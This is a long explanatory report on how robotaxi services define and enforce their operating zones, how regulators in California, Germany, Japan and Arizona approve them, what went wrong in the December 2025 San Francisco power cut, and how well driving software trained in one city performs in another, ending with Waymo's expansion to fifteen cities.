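The DMV can also shrink an ODD after approving it. Instead of suspending a permit, it can reduce the fleet or hours, restrict the area, road types or weather, or make the company put staff back in the cars. It can do this immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. In November 2026 state regulators barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

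Local emergency officials can send companies a message marking an area that robotaxis must leave or avoid. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to certify that they will send that order to their fleets within two minutes. The cars themselves don't have to be gone by then, which might be impossible for a car boxed in by fire engines. The California DMV settled on this wording after commenters objected that an earlier draft went further than the state law behind it.

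### Permission to drive, to charge and to serve

Waymo's permitted area in California is larger than the area it serves, partly because a robotaxi company needs two approvals. The DMV approved Waymo's enlarged map on November 21, 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, approved paid driverless rides there nearly nine months later, on August 14, 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

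The older Northern California area covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News. Waymo uses lighter shading on its new map for the added area, which includes Alameda, Contra Costa, Napa, Marin, Sonoma and Solano counties. Mass Transit reported that even after the second approval, it was unclear when people there could order a ride.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) changes the geography but keeps the other operating conditions that the DMV approved in March 2025. Those conditions already allowed driving at all speeds and in all rain, so Waymo had little left to expand except the area.

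### Germany, Japan and Arizona

Under a 2021 German law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority issues an operating permit for the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant federal state separately approves a defined operating area of public road. The operator also needs a Technical Supervisor. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes this person as responsible for keeping the vehicle within traffic law without watching it all the time. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, or switch the vehicle off.

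Since April 2023, a Level 4 service in Japan has needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. The commission first asks the local mayor for an opinion, and the transport ministry approves the vehicle separately. The Eiheiji carts were the first to complete this process.

Arizona requires much less. Under a 2021 law, a company files a plan for dealing with the police and a statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. The state does not approve a map. Trucking Dive lists Arizona with Texas and Michigan among the states that already allow freight deliveries with no safety operator.

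In Germany and Japan, officials can object to a particular road before a service starts, but a company has to go back to them for each new area. In Arizona, a company can expand as soon as it thinks its cars are ready, and a town may learn about a problem only by seeing how the cars drive on its roads.

### Keeping the car inside

A route planner stores the streets as a network of junctions joined by stretches of road, and searches that network for the quickest path. The developer enforces a geofence by removing the forbidden stretches from the network, so the planner can't return a route that uses them. The app can also refuse a destination outside the boundary before a car sets off.

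Limits that depend on the time are only slightly harder. The imaginary ODD closes the street outside the school from 8 am. If a car is due to enter that street at 7:58, a two-minute delay would make it arrive at 8:00, so a sensible developer would close the street a few minutes early.

Weather is much harder because it has to be measured first. The tighter rain limit suggested earlier was 2.5 mm an hour, averaged over two minutes. A common type of rain gauge collects water in a small bucket that tips after every 0.2 mm of rain. At 2.5 mm an hour, it tips about once every five minutes, so most two-minute periods would show no rain, and those with a single tip would show 6 mm an hour. The company would need a more sensitive gauge or a longer average, which would respond more slowly to a sudden downpour.

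Standing water is a harder problem because a thin film and a foot of water can look much the same in a camera image, and a calm surface can reflect laser pulses away from the scanner. Waymo had approval to operate in all rain, but it still paused service in San Francisco on November 18, 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). An unmapped road closure raises a similar problem, since a closed road can look much like an open one with a few leftover cones.

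A more sensitive detector also gives more false alarms. If 800 cars each check for flooding once a minute, ten hours a day, they make 480,000 checks a day. A detector that wrongly reports a flood once in 10,000 checks would cause 48 needless stops or detours a day. California makes applicants describe how they identify weather that should stop the car, which is much easier than providing a measured detection rate.

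### From detection to a stop

Suppose the rain passes the limit while one of the pilot's cars is a mile from its destination. The software first has to check whether the change is real, because a passing lorry can drench the sensors for a second or two. It then slows the car to allow more time to choose a response. The planner could mark a flooded underpass as closed and look for another route, but no route avoids rain that covers the whole zone.

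The car can also request remote assistance. Under California's definition, a remote assistant may give the car information, advice or a new goal, or tell it to stop, but may not steer or brake in real time. The assistant might confirm that a lane is open or point out a place to park. If nobody can resolve the problem, the car drives to the safest place it can reach and stops there, a state called a minimal risk condition. After a serious fault, the car may have time only to stop, without first driving somewhere safer.

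Companies must certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the ODD, but a car caught in heavy rain is already outside it and still has to get off the road. The same rules let a car continue until it reaches a safe location, so the certification presumably forbids continuing the trip but allows the drive to safety.

Stopping on a freeway may increase the risk of a crash, even though it is meant to reduce it. A human driver who is travelling at 65 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 128 metres to stop on a dry road. If that driver comes round a bend and the stationary car is closer than that, they have to swerve or hit it.

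Even without a crash, a car that stops for ten minutes in a lane carrying 600 vehicles an hour delays about 100 of them, possibly including an ambulance. California asks companies to explain how a failing car will move clear of traffic "to the extent practicable", but on a narrow street full of parked cars, it may not be able to move far.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune (2025)). Traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo cars turned on their hazard lights and stopped at intersections, while others stopped in the middle of them.

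Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests had created a backlog. Waymo gave regulators a fuller account in January (Waymo, 2026). The city's reply in February, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), drew on emergency, fire and transport records.

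| Time | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pm | First traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reaching the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
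| 5:32 pm | The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car then blocks a fire unit | SFMTA |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher calling about that car is still on hold | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city reach their peak | SFMTA |

The two accounts mostly agree, except about the afternoon. Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours. The city's records show firefighters moving a car at about 2:20 pm and dispatchers calling Waymo's emergency line from around 3 pm. Both could be true if those early cars had stopped for other reasons. The peak after 5:55 pm also shows that suspending a service does not clear the streets, because the cars still have to return through the same dark junctions.

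Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is the number of stops rather than cars. Waymo said that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some were unrelated to traffic lights being out. The rest, at most 64, needed someone to fetch the car. The figure given at a city hearing in March was at least 63 (SFCTA).

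A two-minute stop counts the same as a fifty-minute one in the 96% figure, which makes the figure less reassuring. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote worker looked after.

The city's figures have weaknesses too. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. But SFMTA staff keep records to run services, and they admit that it is hard to separate the cars' effect from the power cut's. They also think they missed many incidents because people dealing with the emergency had more urgent work than filling in reports.

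Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency number, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. The calls averaged five minutes, and one lasted 53. California's new rules require companies to answer within 30 seconds.

### Why they all needed help at once

By Waymo's account, its cars could handle dark traffic signals, so strictly speaking most of them had not left their ODD. There were too few human assistants to answer the cars' requests. A developer can test a car at dark junctions one at a time and never discover this shortage, because an assistant is always free.

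In a made-up example, 800 cars share five assistants, who take 30 seconds over each request and can together answer 600 an hour. On a normal day each car asks once every two hours, which makes 400 requests an hour, and waits are short. In a power cut, each moving car asks every 25 minutes. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 1,920 requests an hour, more than three times what the assistants can answer. But cars stop while they wait, so the queue grows until only about 250 are moving and 550 are waiting, for about 55 minutes each.

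Doubling the staff to ten would still leave 300 cars waiting. The company would need at least 16 assistants to keep up, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. If the cars sent a quarter as many requests, the original five assistants could handle them with almost no queue.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and it has since chosen to reduce them. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there treat dark signals as expected and request confirmation less often. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals surge. The fix probably works, but it means fewer human checks when junctions are most confusing, so the cars have to handle dark signals well without them.

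Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the assistants handle each car separately.

Storms and mobile network failures can affect a whole fleet in the same way. San Francisco asked regulators to require companies to write emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to test those plans with the city. Waymo said the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the utilities commission needed to address. The DMV's April rules require companies to explain how they decide how many assistants to have available.

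The city's case got stronger on July 4, 2026, when Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around the fireworks. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews had not worked as designed. Some residents wanted the cars kept away from big events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, accepted that as a short-term measure in some cases, but said hospital staff and night cleaners still have to get to and from work.

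### Could a remote driver widen the ODD?

A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle from a distance, usually using camera images. Hans and Walter compare this with remote assistance for a Level 4 lorry that travels between depots, mainly on motorways. An assistant can help only after the lorry has stopped, because the automated system still does all the driving. A remote driver can take over while the lorry is moving, so they could drive it through a stretch of roadworks and then hand control back to the automated system, avoiding the risks of a stop.

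Hans and Walter argue that automated and remote driving have different weak points. Automated systems have most trouble with temporary changes and unpredictable road users, which people understand quickly. Remote drivers need a fast, steady network, and gaps in coverage split their ODD into what they call "ODD-Islands". If the automated system drives where the signal is weak and a remote driver drives where the road is confusing, the combined ODD can be larger than either alone, though it still excludes confusing roads with a weak signal.

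The comparison is based on reasoning, without measurements of a combined service, and Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving. Waymo and Zoox both use remote assistance. The researchers suggest that robotaxi companies prefer it because it is simpler to build, but it also works better than remote driving over a poor connection.

*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) analysed Vay's remote driving on Las Vegas streets between August 2023 and October 2024. Drivers' average speed rose with experience, especially over their first 300 kilometres, and levelled off from about 400 kilometres at 0.35 to 0.42 kilometres a minute (13 to 16 mph). Drivers who had trained in detail on the particular ODD did better than those with other training, so a company entering a new city may have to train its remote drivers again.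 The study did not test how well remote drivers respond when an automated car requests help, when they may have only a few seconds to understand the situation.

Remote driving would also have worked poorly during the San Francisco power cut. If each rescue in the made-up example took two minutes instead of 30 seconds, the five staff could handle only 150 an hour, and about 60 of the 800 cars would be moving.

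## Does a driving system tuned in one place work in another?

A driving system tuned in one place usually works in another, but less well. In experiments, driving software makes more mistakes in a city missing from its training data, though local data or practice on a local map can recover much of the lost performance. Developers report that their newest systems need little local work. Almost all of this evidence concerns ordinary driving, because the tests are far too short to include many dangerous events.

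Machine-learning researchers call the problem distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training or test data and those it later meets. Moving to a new city can cause it in three ways:

- Familiar situations become more common. A car that used to meet roadworks once a week now meets them every hour.
- New kinds of situation appear, such as trams in a city where the old one had none.
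- The same scene calls for different behaviour, because the law or local custom differs. An empty two-lane road can look much the same in Boston and Singapore, but a car should keep right in Boston and left in Singapore.

A company can use its own driving records to predict the effect of more roadworks, if the records are long enough. Records from a city without trams won't help it predict the effect of trams, and software tuned on them can use the wrong side of the road in another country.

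### When familiar situations become more common

Suppose a system fails once per million miles on simple roads and 20 times per million miles on complex ones. Its overall failure rate is the average of the two, weighted by how many miles it drives on each.

| | Share of complex miles | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot zone | 2% | 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38 |
| Whole city | 20% | 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 20 = 4.8 |

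The software is equally good in both places, yet it fails about three and a half times as often in the city.

A company that knew both rates could do this calculation before it moved, but a pilot provides very little information about the complex roads. Only 20,000 of a million pilot miles are complex, and the company should expect 0.4 failures on them. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.4), or 67%. By the 3/r rule, driving 20,000 miles without a failure shows only that the complex rate is below about 150 per million, and at 150 the city-wide rate would be about 31. So even if the company knew the simple rate exactly, its pilot data would be consistent with any rate from about 1 to 31 failures per million miles in the city.

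The company needs 150,000 complex miles without a failure to show that the complex rate is no higher than 20. Collecting them would take 7.5 million total miles in the pilot zone, or almost seven years for the 20 cars imagined earlier, compared with 750,000 miles in the city. The company could speed this up by sending cars to the zone's complex streets and counting failures there separately. It would then have plenty of data on a few difficult junctions, but these might not resemble the others in the city.

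General Motors' counts of roadworks in San Francisco and the Phoenix suburbs showed that the share of complex driving can differ at least this much between real places. Wayve says London has 20 times as much "dynamic construction" as San Francisco and 10 times as many vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, according to City AM's *Wayve*. Wayve has an interest in making London sound hard, but few people who have driven there would dispute that it has more of both.

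### New situations, and old ones with new rules

Reweighting doesn't work for a situation that never occurred in the pilot, because the company has no failure rate for it. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, trained a planner on two university campuses, a suburb and a test site, then tried it on three unfamiliar maps in Japan. Over eight seconds, the planned paths moved sideways from the line of their starting lane by an average of 4.5 metres on a research campus, 4.8 in a suburb and 31.9 in an open park. All four training areas had roads with lanes in opposite directions, but the park was laid out differently. The measure is crude, since a correct turn also moves the car sideways, but the average in the park is still large.

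If the software could at least recognise that a situation is new, the car could slow down or request assistance. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests this by removing left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and checking whether a detector flags them as unfamiliar. It also uses a separate set of recordings in which the city, weather and time of day change.

A new city can look familiar to driving software and still have different rules. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained software on driving in Singapore and ran it in a simulated Boston. In one example, it controlled four cars and kept them on the left, as in Singapore. Two met head-on after 3.6 seconds, and none reached its destination. More practice in Singapore would probably have strengthened the habit. A developer can program the software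 to use the correct side of the road, but it's harder to specify who normally gives way in a narrow street because nobody publishes those customs.

### Germany to the United States, 2020

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained software to find cars in laser-scanner data from in and around Karlsruhe, then tested it on Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The software's average precision for unobstructed cars within 30 metres was 11.9 out of 100, compared with 85.3 when the same software was trained on Waymo's data.

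The German-trained detector mostly found the American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them. The best-selling vehicle was a five-metre pickup in the United States and the four-metre Volkswagen Golf in Germany. The test counted a detection as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least 70%. A centred box that is 12% too small in each dimension has an overlap of 68% (0.88³), so it would count as a miss.

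| Change to the German-trained detector | Score on the American data |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Add the average size difference to every predicted box | 16.2 |
| Train further on German scenes with the cars resized to American averages | 53.3 |
| Train further on 10 labelled American scenes | 70.9 |
| Replace each predicted size with the car's true size | 77.1 |

Replacing the sizes with the true ones closed almost nine tenths of the gap. A real car has no access to the true sizes, but using ten labelled scenes worked nearly as well. Most of the large drop in performance came from one simple bias, and a developer could correct much of it with little labelled data.

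The recordings also came from different sensors. Waymo's had about ten times as many laser points per car as those in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. *AutoExpert* (2025) attributes the poor results of a detector moved from one American dataset to nuScenes to differences between laser scanners. A robotaxi company usually uses the same sensors in each city, so it avoids this part of the problem. Comparing cities within one dataset gives better evidence about the effect of place.

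### Replayed drives and simulated ones

In a replay test, which engineers call open-loop, the software plans a path through a recorded scene, and researchers compare that path with the one the human driver took. The recording stays the same whatever the software plans. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the software directs, so each decision affects the next scene.

Suppose the software steers 10 centimetres too far right every second and never corrects itself. Each one-second plan is wrong by 10 centimetres in a replay, but in a closed-loop test the car is a metre off course after ten seconds and may have hit the kerb.

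The two tests can therefore give opposite results for the same remedy. When Li and colleagues trained their planner further on three cities from nuPlan, another public dataset, its replay error fell in each city they had held out, but its closed-loop driving got worse. Two other methods they tried had low errors partly because they planned paths on which the car hardly moved.

### Boston to Singapore, in recordings

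Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, tested planners on nuScenes, a set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars with the same sensors. One planner, SparseDrive, is a neural network that turns camera images into a planned path. They trained it on the Boston drives, then replayed Singapore drives and compared its plan for the next three seconds with the path the human driver took. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training, with varying amounts of Singapore data.

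| Singapore data used | Average error, ordinary fine-tuning | Plans that hit something | Average error with RoCA | Plans that hit something with RoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 m | 0.17% | 0.79 m | 0.15% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 0.89 m | 0.20% | 0.71 m | 0.15% |
| 15%, chosen at random | 0.82 m | 0.19% | 0.63 m | 0.13% |
| All | 0.54 m | 0.11% | 0.49 m | 0.10% |

When a system was moved from Boston to Singapore, ordinary fine-tuning on all of the local data cut the error by 40%, but using 15% of the data cut it by only 9% and didn't reduce collisions. When a system was moved from Singapore to Boston, 15% of the local data cut the error by 30%. So a little local data may not always be enough.

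RoCA, the researchers' own method, learns a library of typical situations, each paired with a suitable path, and compares new scenes with them. The comparison also measures uncertainty, which the researchers used to pick the most informative local scenes. When they picked 15% of the data this way, the error was 0.56 metres, almost as low as with ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. The collision figures are less reliable because the validation set has only about 6,000 samples for both cities together, so 0.1% is six samples at most.

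Results also vary within Singapore. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a Boston-trained SparseDrive had an average error of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. The collision rate was 0.10% in Queenstown but 0.51% in Holland Village. A company that tried its software in only one of these districts could badly misjudge how it would perform across the city. Letting the software adapt as it processed the new scenes reduced the error by 5 to 15%, but it remained well above the Boston figure in all three districts.

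### Streets the software has memorised

Testing a system on the streets where it was trained can also overstate its ability, because it has memorised them. In NAVSIM, a standard replay test for driving software, nearly 90% of the test scenes are within four metres of a training scene. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, divided the same recordings by area so that training and test streets hardly overlapped. They trained each model once on the original division and once on the new one, then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set.

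| Model | Streets mostly familiar | Streets unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| Baseline with no cameras or other sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 |

The scores are out of 100, and a plan that leaves the road scores zero. The share of DiffusionDrive's plans that scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Its score fell by 6.9 points at spots that a training drive for the original version had passed in the same direction, and by only 0.7 points elsewhere. Some models drew stretches of road that no camera could see.

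Memorising the streets helps a robotaxi that never leaves its zone, as long as the street layout stays the same. It becomes a problem when the company uses scores from that zone to predict how the car will perform elsewhere. The choice of model also mattered, since DrivoR did better on unfamiliar streets than DiffusionDrive did on familiar ones.

Researchers disagree to some extent about how much driving scores depend on memorising places. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for DrivoR in a test that included artificially redrawn scenes, so they considered memorisation an unlikely explanation for good scores. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested on the original recordings, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in other cities. The baseline without sensors also lost 3.3 points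 in Pittsburgh, so some of the drop was unrelated to recognising places. The two experiments used different models and scenes, and nobody has yet shown whether the larger drop in Pittsburgh would also appear in redrawn scenes.

### Boston to Singapore, in a simulator

Closed-loop results look much worse at first. In the main experiment by Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, a car driven by software that had learned from human driving in Boston reached its destination in 42% of simulated Singapore scenes. It left the road in 36% and was involved in a collision in about 4%. In most of the other failures, it ran out of time.

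The change of city explains only part of the 58% failure rate. Software trained on the same amount of driving in Singapore still failed there 45% of the time, so training in a different city accounts for about 13 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from having so little data, since the researchers trained the software on 3,200 nine-second scenes, or eight hours of driving.

Their remedy, called NOMAD, needs no recordings of human drivers in the new city. It works in four steps:

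1. The developer loads a lane-level map of the new city into a simulator, along with speed limits and a rough traffic density.
2. The simulator places cars on the map and gives each one a destination.
3. Copies of the software drive all the cars. They gain points for arriving and lose points for colliding or leaving the road.
4. A penalty discourages the software from drifting too far from the human driving it learned in the old city.

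After this practice, the success rate in Singapore was between 87% and 94%, depending on the saved version of the software. The software left the road in under 1% of scenes. The same practice in Boston helped much less in Singapore, so the local map seems to matter more than the extra practice. Without the penalty and the human driving data, the cars still arrived, but they moved less like cars with human drivers.

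The simulator gives the software the positions of nearby vehicles and roads, so the experiment doesn't test cameras or laser scanners. The researchers also found weaknesses where the map was incomplete, such as at kerbside parking and unmapped entrances. They describe NOMAD as a cheap way to adapt software and don't claim the result is ready for real streets.

Training in a single place can produce even worse results. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares three methods that learned to drive in one town of the CARLA simulator. Their success rates in four other towns averaged 14%, 7% and 6%. The method with the lowest success rate had the slowest collisions, at about 5 km/h compared with 11 km/h for the others. Its developers attribute this to the way it assesses risk, but the collisions may also have been slower because the car made little progress.

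### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Local fine-tuning has the most evidence behind it. It worked for detecting cars in 2020 and for planning paths in Singapore, although the amount of data it needed varied a lot. It can also make software worse at what it learned earlier. To limit this, Li and colleagues mixed 20 scenes from the new suburb with 200 from the original training areas. The average sideways offset over the three new maps fell from 12.4 to 6.9 metres, although all 20 new scenes came from one of those maps. They had also tried switching between four specialised versions of the planner, but even choosing the best version for every scene would have reduced the offset by only about a metre.

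More varied training data can help before a company has any local data. Li and colleagues cut the offset in the open park from 31.9 to 11.1 metres by rotating and bending the lanes in their existing scenes and deleting some lane edges. *Dash2Sim* (2026) covers roadworks in 17 cities and finds that training on Los Angeles alone improved planning in most of the others, which suggests the software had lacked examples of roadworks more than examples of each city. *CityGen* (2026) proposes adding variety with synthetic city scenes, training on them before real scenes from Singapore and then testing in Boston.

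A developer still has to decide which data to add. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 sets of recordings used to train software that predicts where road users will go. Its measure of similarity between two sets correlated strongly with how well software trained on one worked on the other. A company could use this measure to estimate which of its existing cities is most like the next one, and so how much new data it will need.

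It's less clear that relying less on detailed maps makes software more portable. Dropping the map removes the work of making one for each city. But DrivoR, which neither uses nor draws an explicit map, still lost 3.4 points on unfamiliar streets. When Poh and colleagues stopped training DiffusionDrive to draw maps, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar streets hardly changed, and for Latent TransFuser it grew. The networks had memorised places just from learning to drive. NOMAD's success also shows how much a system can learn from a good local map.

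### What Waymo and Wayve report

Both companies have published their own results on larger models and datasets, but both benefit if people believe that expansion is easy.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo trained 84 models, the largest with 118 million adjustable numbers, to predict how road users will move. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, more than 50,000 times as much as in the Boston experiment. Prediction errors fell steadily as they used more computing power for training. The best way to use ten times the computing power was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

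Waymo's team also fine-tuned some of the models to drive in a simulator where some road users followed recordings and others reacted to the car. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training increased, so replay and closed-loop results improved together. This differs from the results for Li's planner, perhaps because Waymo's team changed only the scale of training, not the design.

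The driving data came from cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and the team didn't exclude any city from training to test whether the software would work there. The software can learn from the driving of other cars it observes. Ten miles of observed driving were about as useful for training as two or three miles driven by Waymo's own staff. A company might therefore learn local habits from traffic it records in a new city, but the team mentioned new areas only as a subject for later study.

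Waymo (2025) says that in each new city it compares the system's driving with a proven baseline, identifies local peculiarities and refines the software where necessary. It says these refinements are "becoming fewer with every city", but outsiders would need a count of the changes in each city to check that.

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports taking one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it, adding local rules or using high-definition maps. Only 13 of the cities, about 14%, had no earlier data, and another 47% had a little data from carmakers or other partners. A Wayve (2026) press release announcing $1.2 billion of new investment raised the total to more than 500 cities in a year.

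The 90-city tour involved over 10,000 hours of driving, or roughly 110 hours per city, with a person supervising throughout. Wayve's account doesn't include a rate of interventions or crashes. If the cars averaged 20 mph, they covered about 200,000 miles. That is an eighth of the distance they would need to drive without a crash to show that their rate of reported crashes is no higher than that of human drivers. The tour is good evidence that one model can handle ordinary traffic in many countries under supervision, but not that it can drive safely without a supervisor.

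Wayve's earlier results also involved some local training. After 500 hours of American driving data, its system was "approaching" its British performance according to Autonomous Vehicle International, while UKTN (2025) described the two as equivalent. Ten cars driving eight hours a day could collect that much data in a new country in under a week. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reproduces a company chart in which models trained on both British and American data had lower errors in every region, including Germany, which was not in their training data. The chart supports using varied data, but it shows errors during training, not how safely a car drove. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues read Wayve's results as showing that a large model can work without local data in cities similar to those it was trained on, but still needs it where traffic is distinctly different.

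### What the tests leave out

The tests contain very few dangerous events. The 800 Singapore scenes used to test NOMAD total two hours of traffic. In the worked example, failures on complex roads happen once every 50,000 miles, so two hours would almost never include one. Waymo's dataset is much larger, at 5.6 million miles, but at the 2025 American death rate, that much human driving would include about 0.06 deaths. Baniodeh and colleagues also note that most of the data is uneventful driving, such as going straight.

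Simulation can supply more rare events. In a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026), Waymo says its software is run through complex scenarios over billions of virtual miles before it encounters them on public roads. Engineers can see what the software does when, say, a car comes the wrong way down a slip road. But simulation doesn't tell them how often that happens in a particular city, which they need to know to calculate a failure rate.

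The tests also leave out much of what people do in traffic besides moving. NOMAD's measure of realistic driving doesn't directly assess horns, signals or courtesy gestures, which vary from place to place and often determine who goes first. None of these experiments includes a police officer directing traffic or a queue for remote assistance like the one during San Francisco's power cut.

The studies are also hard to compare. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of software that predicts traffic, finds that differences between datasets make tests across them mostly impractical, so most researchers devise their own tests. Many of the public results also come from the same few cities, especially Boston and Singapore. Both have well-kept roads and drivers who mostly obey the law, so a planner that transfers well between them may still perform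 poorly in Cairo or Mumbai.

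## How far have robotaxi services grown beyond their first zones, and what went wrong?

Waymo's driverless service grew from part of the Phoenix area in 2020 to 15 metropolitan areas in September 2026. Waymo now takes about a year to prepare a new city, compared with about four for Phoenix. In the cities with published results, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Most of its trouble in 2026 came from closed freeway lanes and flooded streets, in both old and new markets. Cruise, by contrast, collapsed because its managers mishandled the aftermath of a crash and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

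### From Chandler to 15 cities

After Phoenix and San Francisco, Waymo added Los Angeles in 2024, Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and ten more cities in 2026. Service began in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando and Nashville in the first months of 2026, according to Westfield's *Waymo's Bumpy Month* (2026). Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed on September 1 and Las Vegas on September 14.

Waymo chose Phoenix in 2016 and opened driverless rides to everyone there in October 2020. In Los Angeles, it began preparing in October 2022 and gave members of the public their first driverless rides 17 months later. Its cars arrived in Denver in early September 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025), and had a person at the wheel for about ten of the next twelve months. Waymo (2026) announced in July that driverless trips there would start soon, with employees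 as the first passengers. Invited riders could take driverless trips a year after the cars arrived.

The starting date is somewhat arbitrary. Waymo (2025) announced its Las Vegas service ten months before the first riders got in, but it had "regularly visited" the city for years. It also found driving there similar to driving in cities it already served, which may help explain the quick launch. Better software may have shortened launch times, but Waymo also has more cars, money and experienced staff than in 2016, and in Phoenix it had to work out how to run a driverless service for the first time.

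Waymo usually invites people from a waiting list first and opens the service to everyone later. Its announcements give both dates for seven of the cities it opened in 2026.

| City | First invited riders | Open to everyone | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando | February 24 | April 15 | 50 |
| Nashville | April 7 | June 25 | 79 |
| Dallas | February 24 | August 4 | 161 |
| Houston | February 24 | August 20 | 177 |
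| San Antonio | February 24 | October 14 | 232 |
| San Diego | September 1 | October 14 | 43 |
| Tampa | September 1 | October 14 | 43 |

This second stage hasn't shortened steadily. Dallas, Houston and San Antonio took longest, and Waymo interrupted service in all three because of storms or flooding. The number of cars may matter too, since a company with only a few dozen cars in a city can't usefully open its app to everyone there.

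First zones are still about as small as they were in 2020, when Waymo's driverless area near Phoenix covered 50 square miles. Denver's first zone covered 60 square miles, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026), and Las Vegas started with 24. But Waymo now expands its zones much faster. In late October 2026 it announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, which is nearly five times the size of the 2020 Phoenix zone. The five areas included San Diego, which had its first riders only eight weeks earlier.

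These additions mostly extended existing zones into neighbouring districts. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes the Los Angeles zone reaching down the coast to Torrance and the San Diego zone reaching north to La Jolla. Extending a zone this way is easier than entering a new city because the next district usually has the same weather, traffic laws and driving habits.

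### Thirteen, fourteen or fifteen?

Published counts of Waymo's markets in late 2026 range from 13 to 15, but they can be reconciled. In July, Quartz (2026) listed 11: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando, Atlanta and Nashville. Adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa gives the 14 in Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Las Vegas was the fifteenth, according to *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

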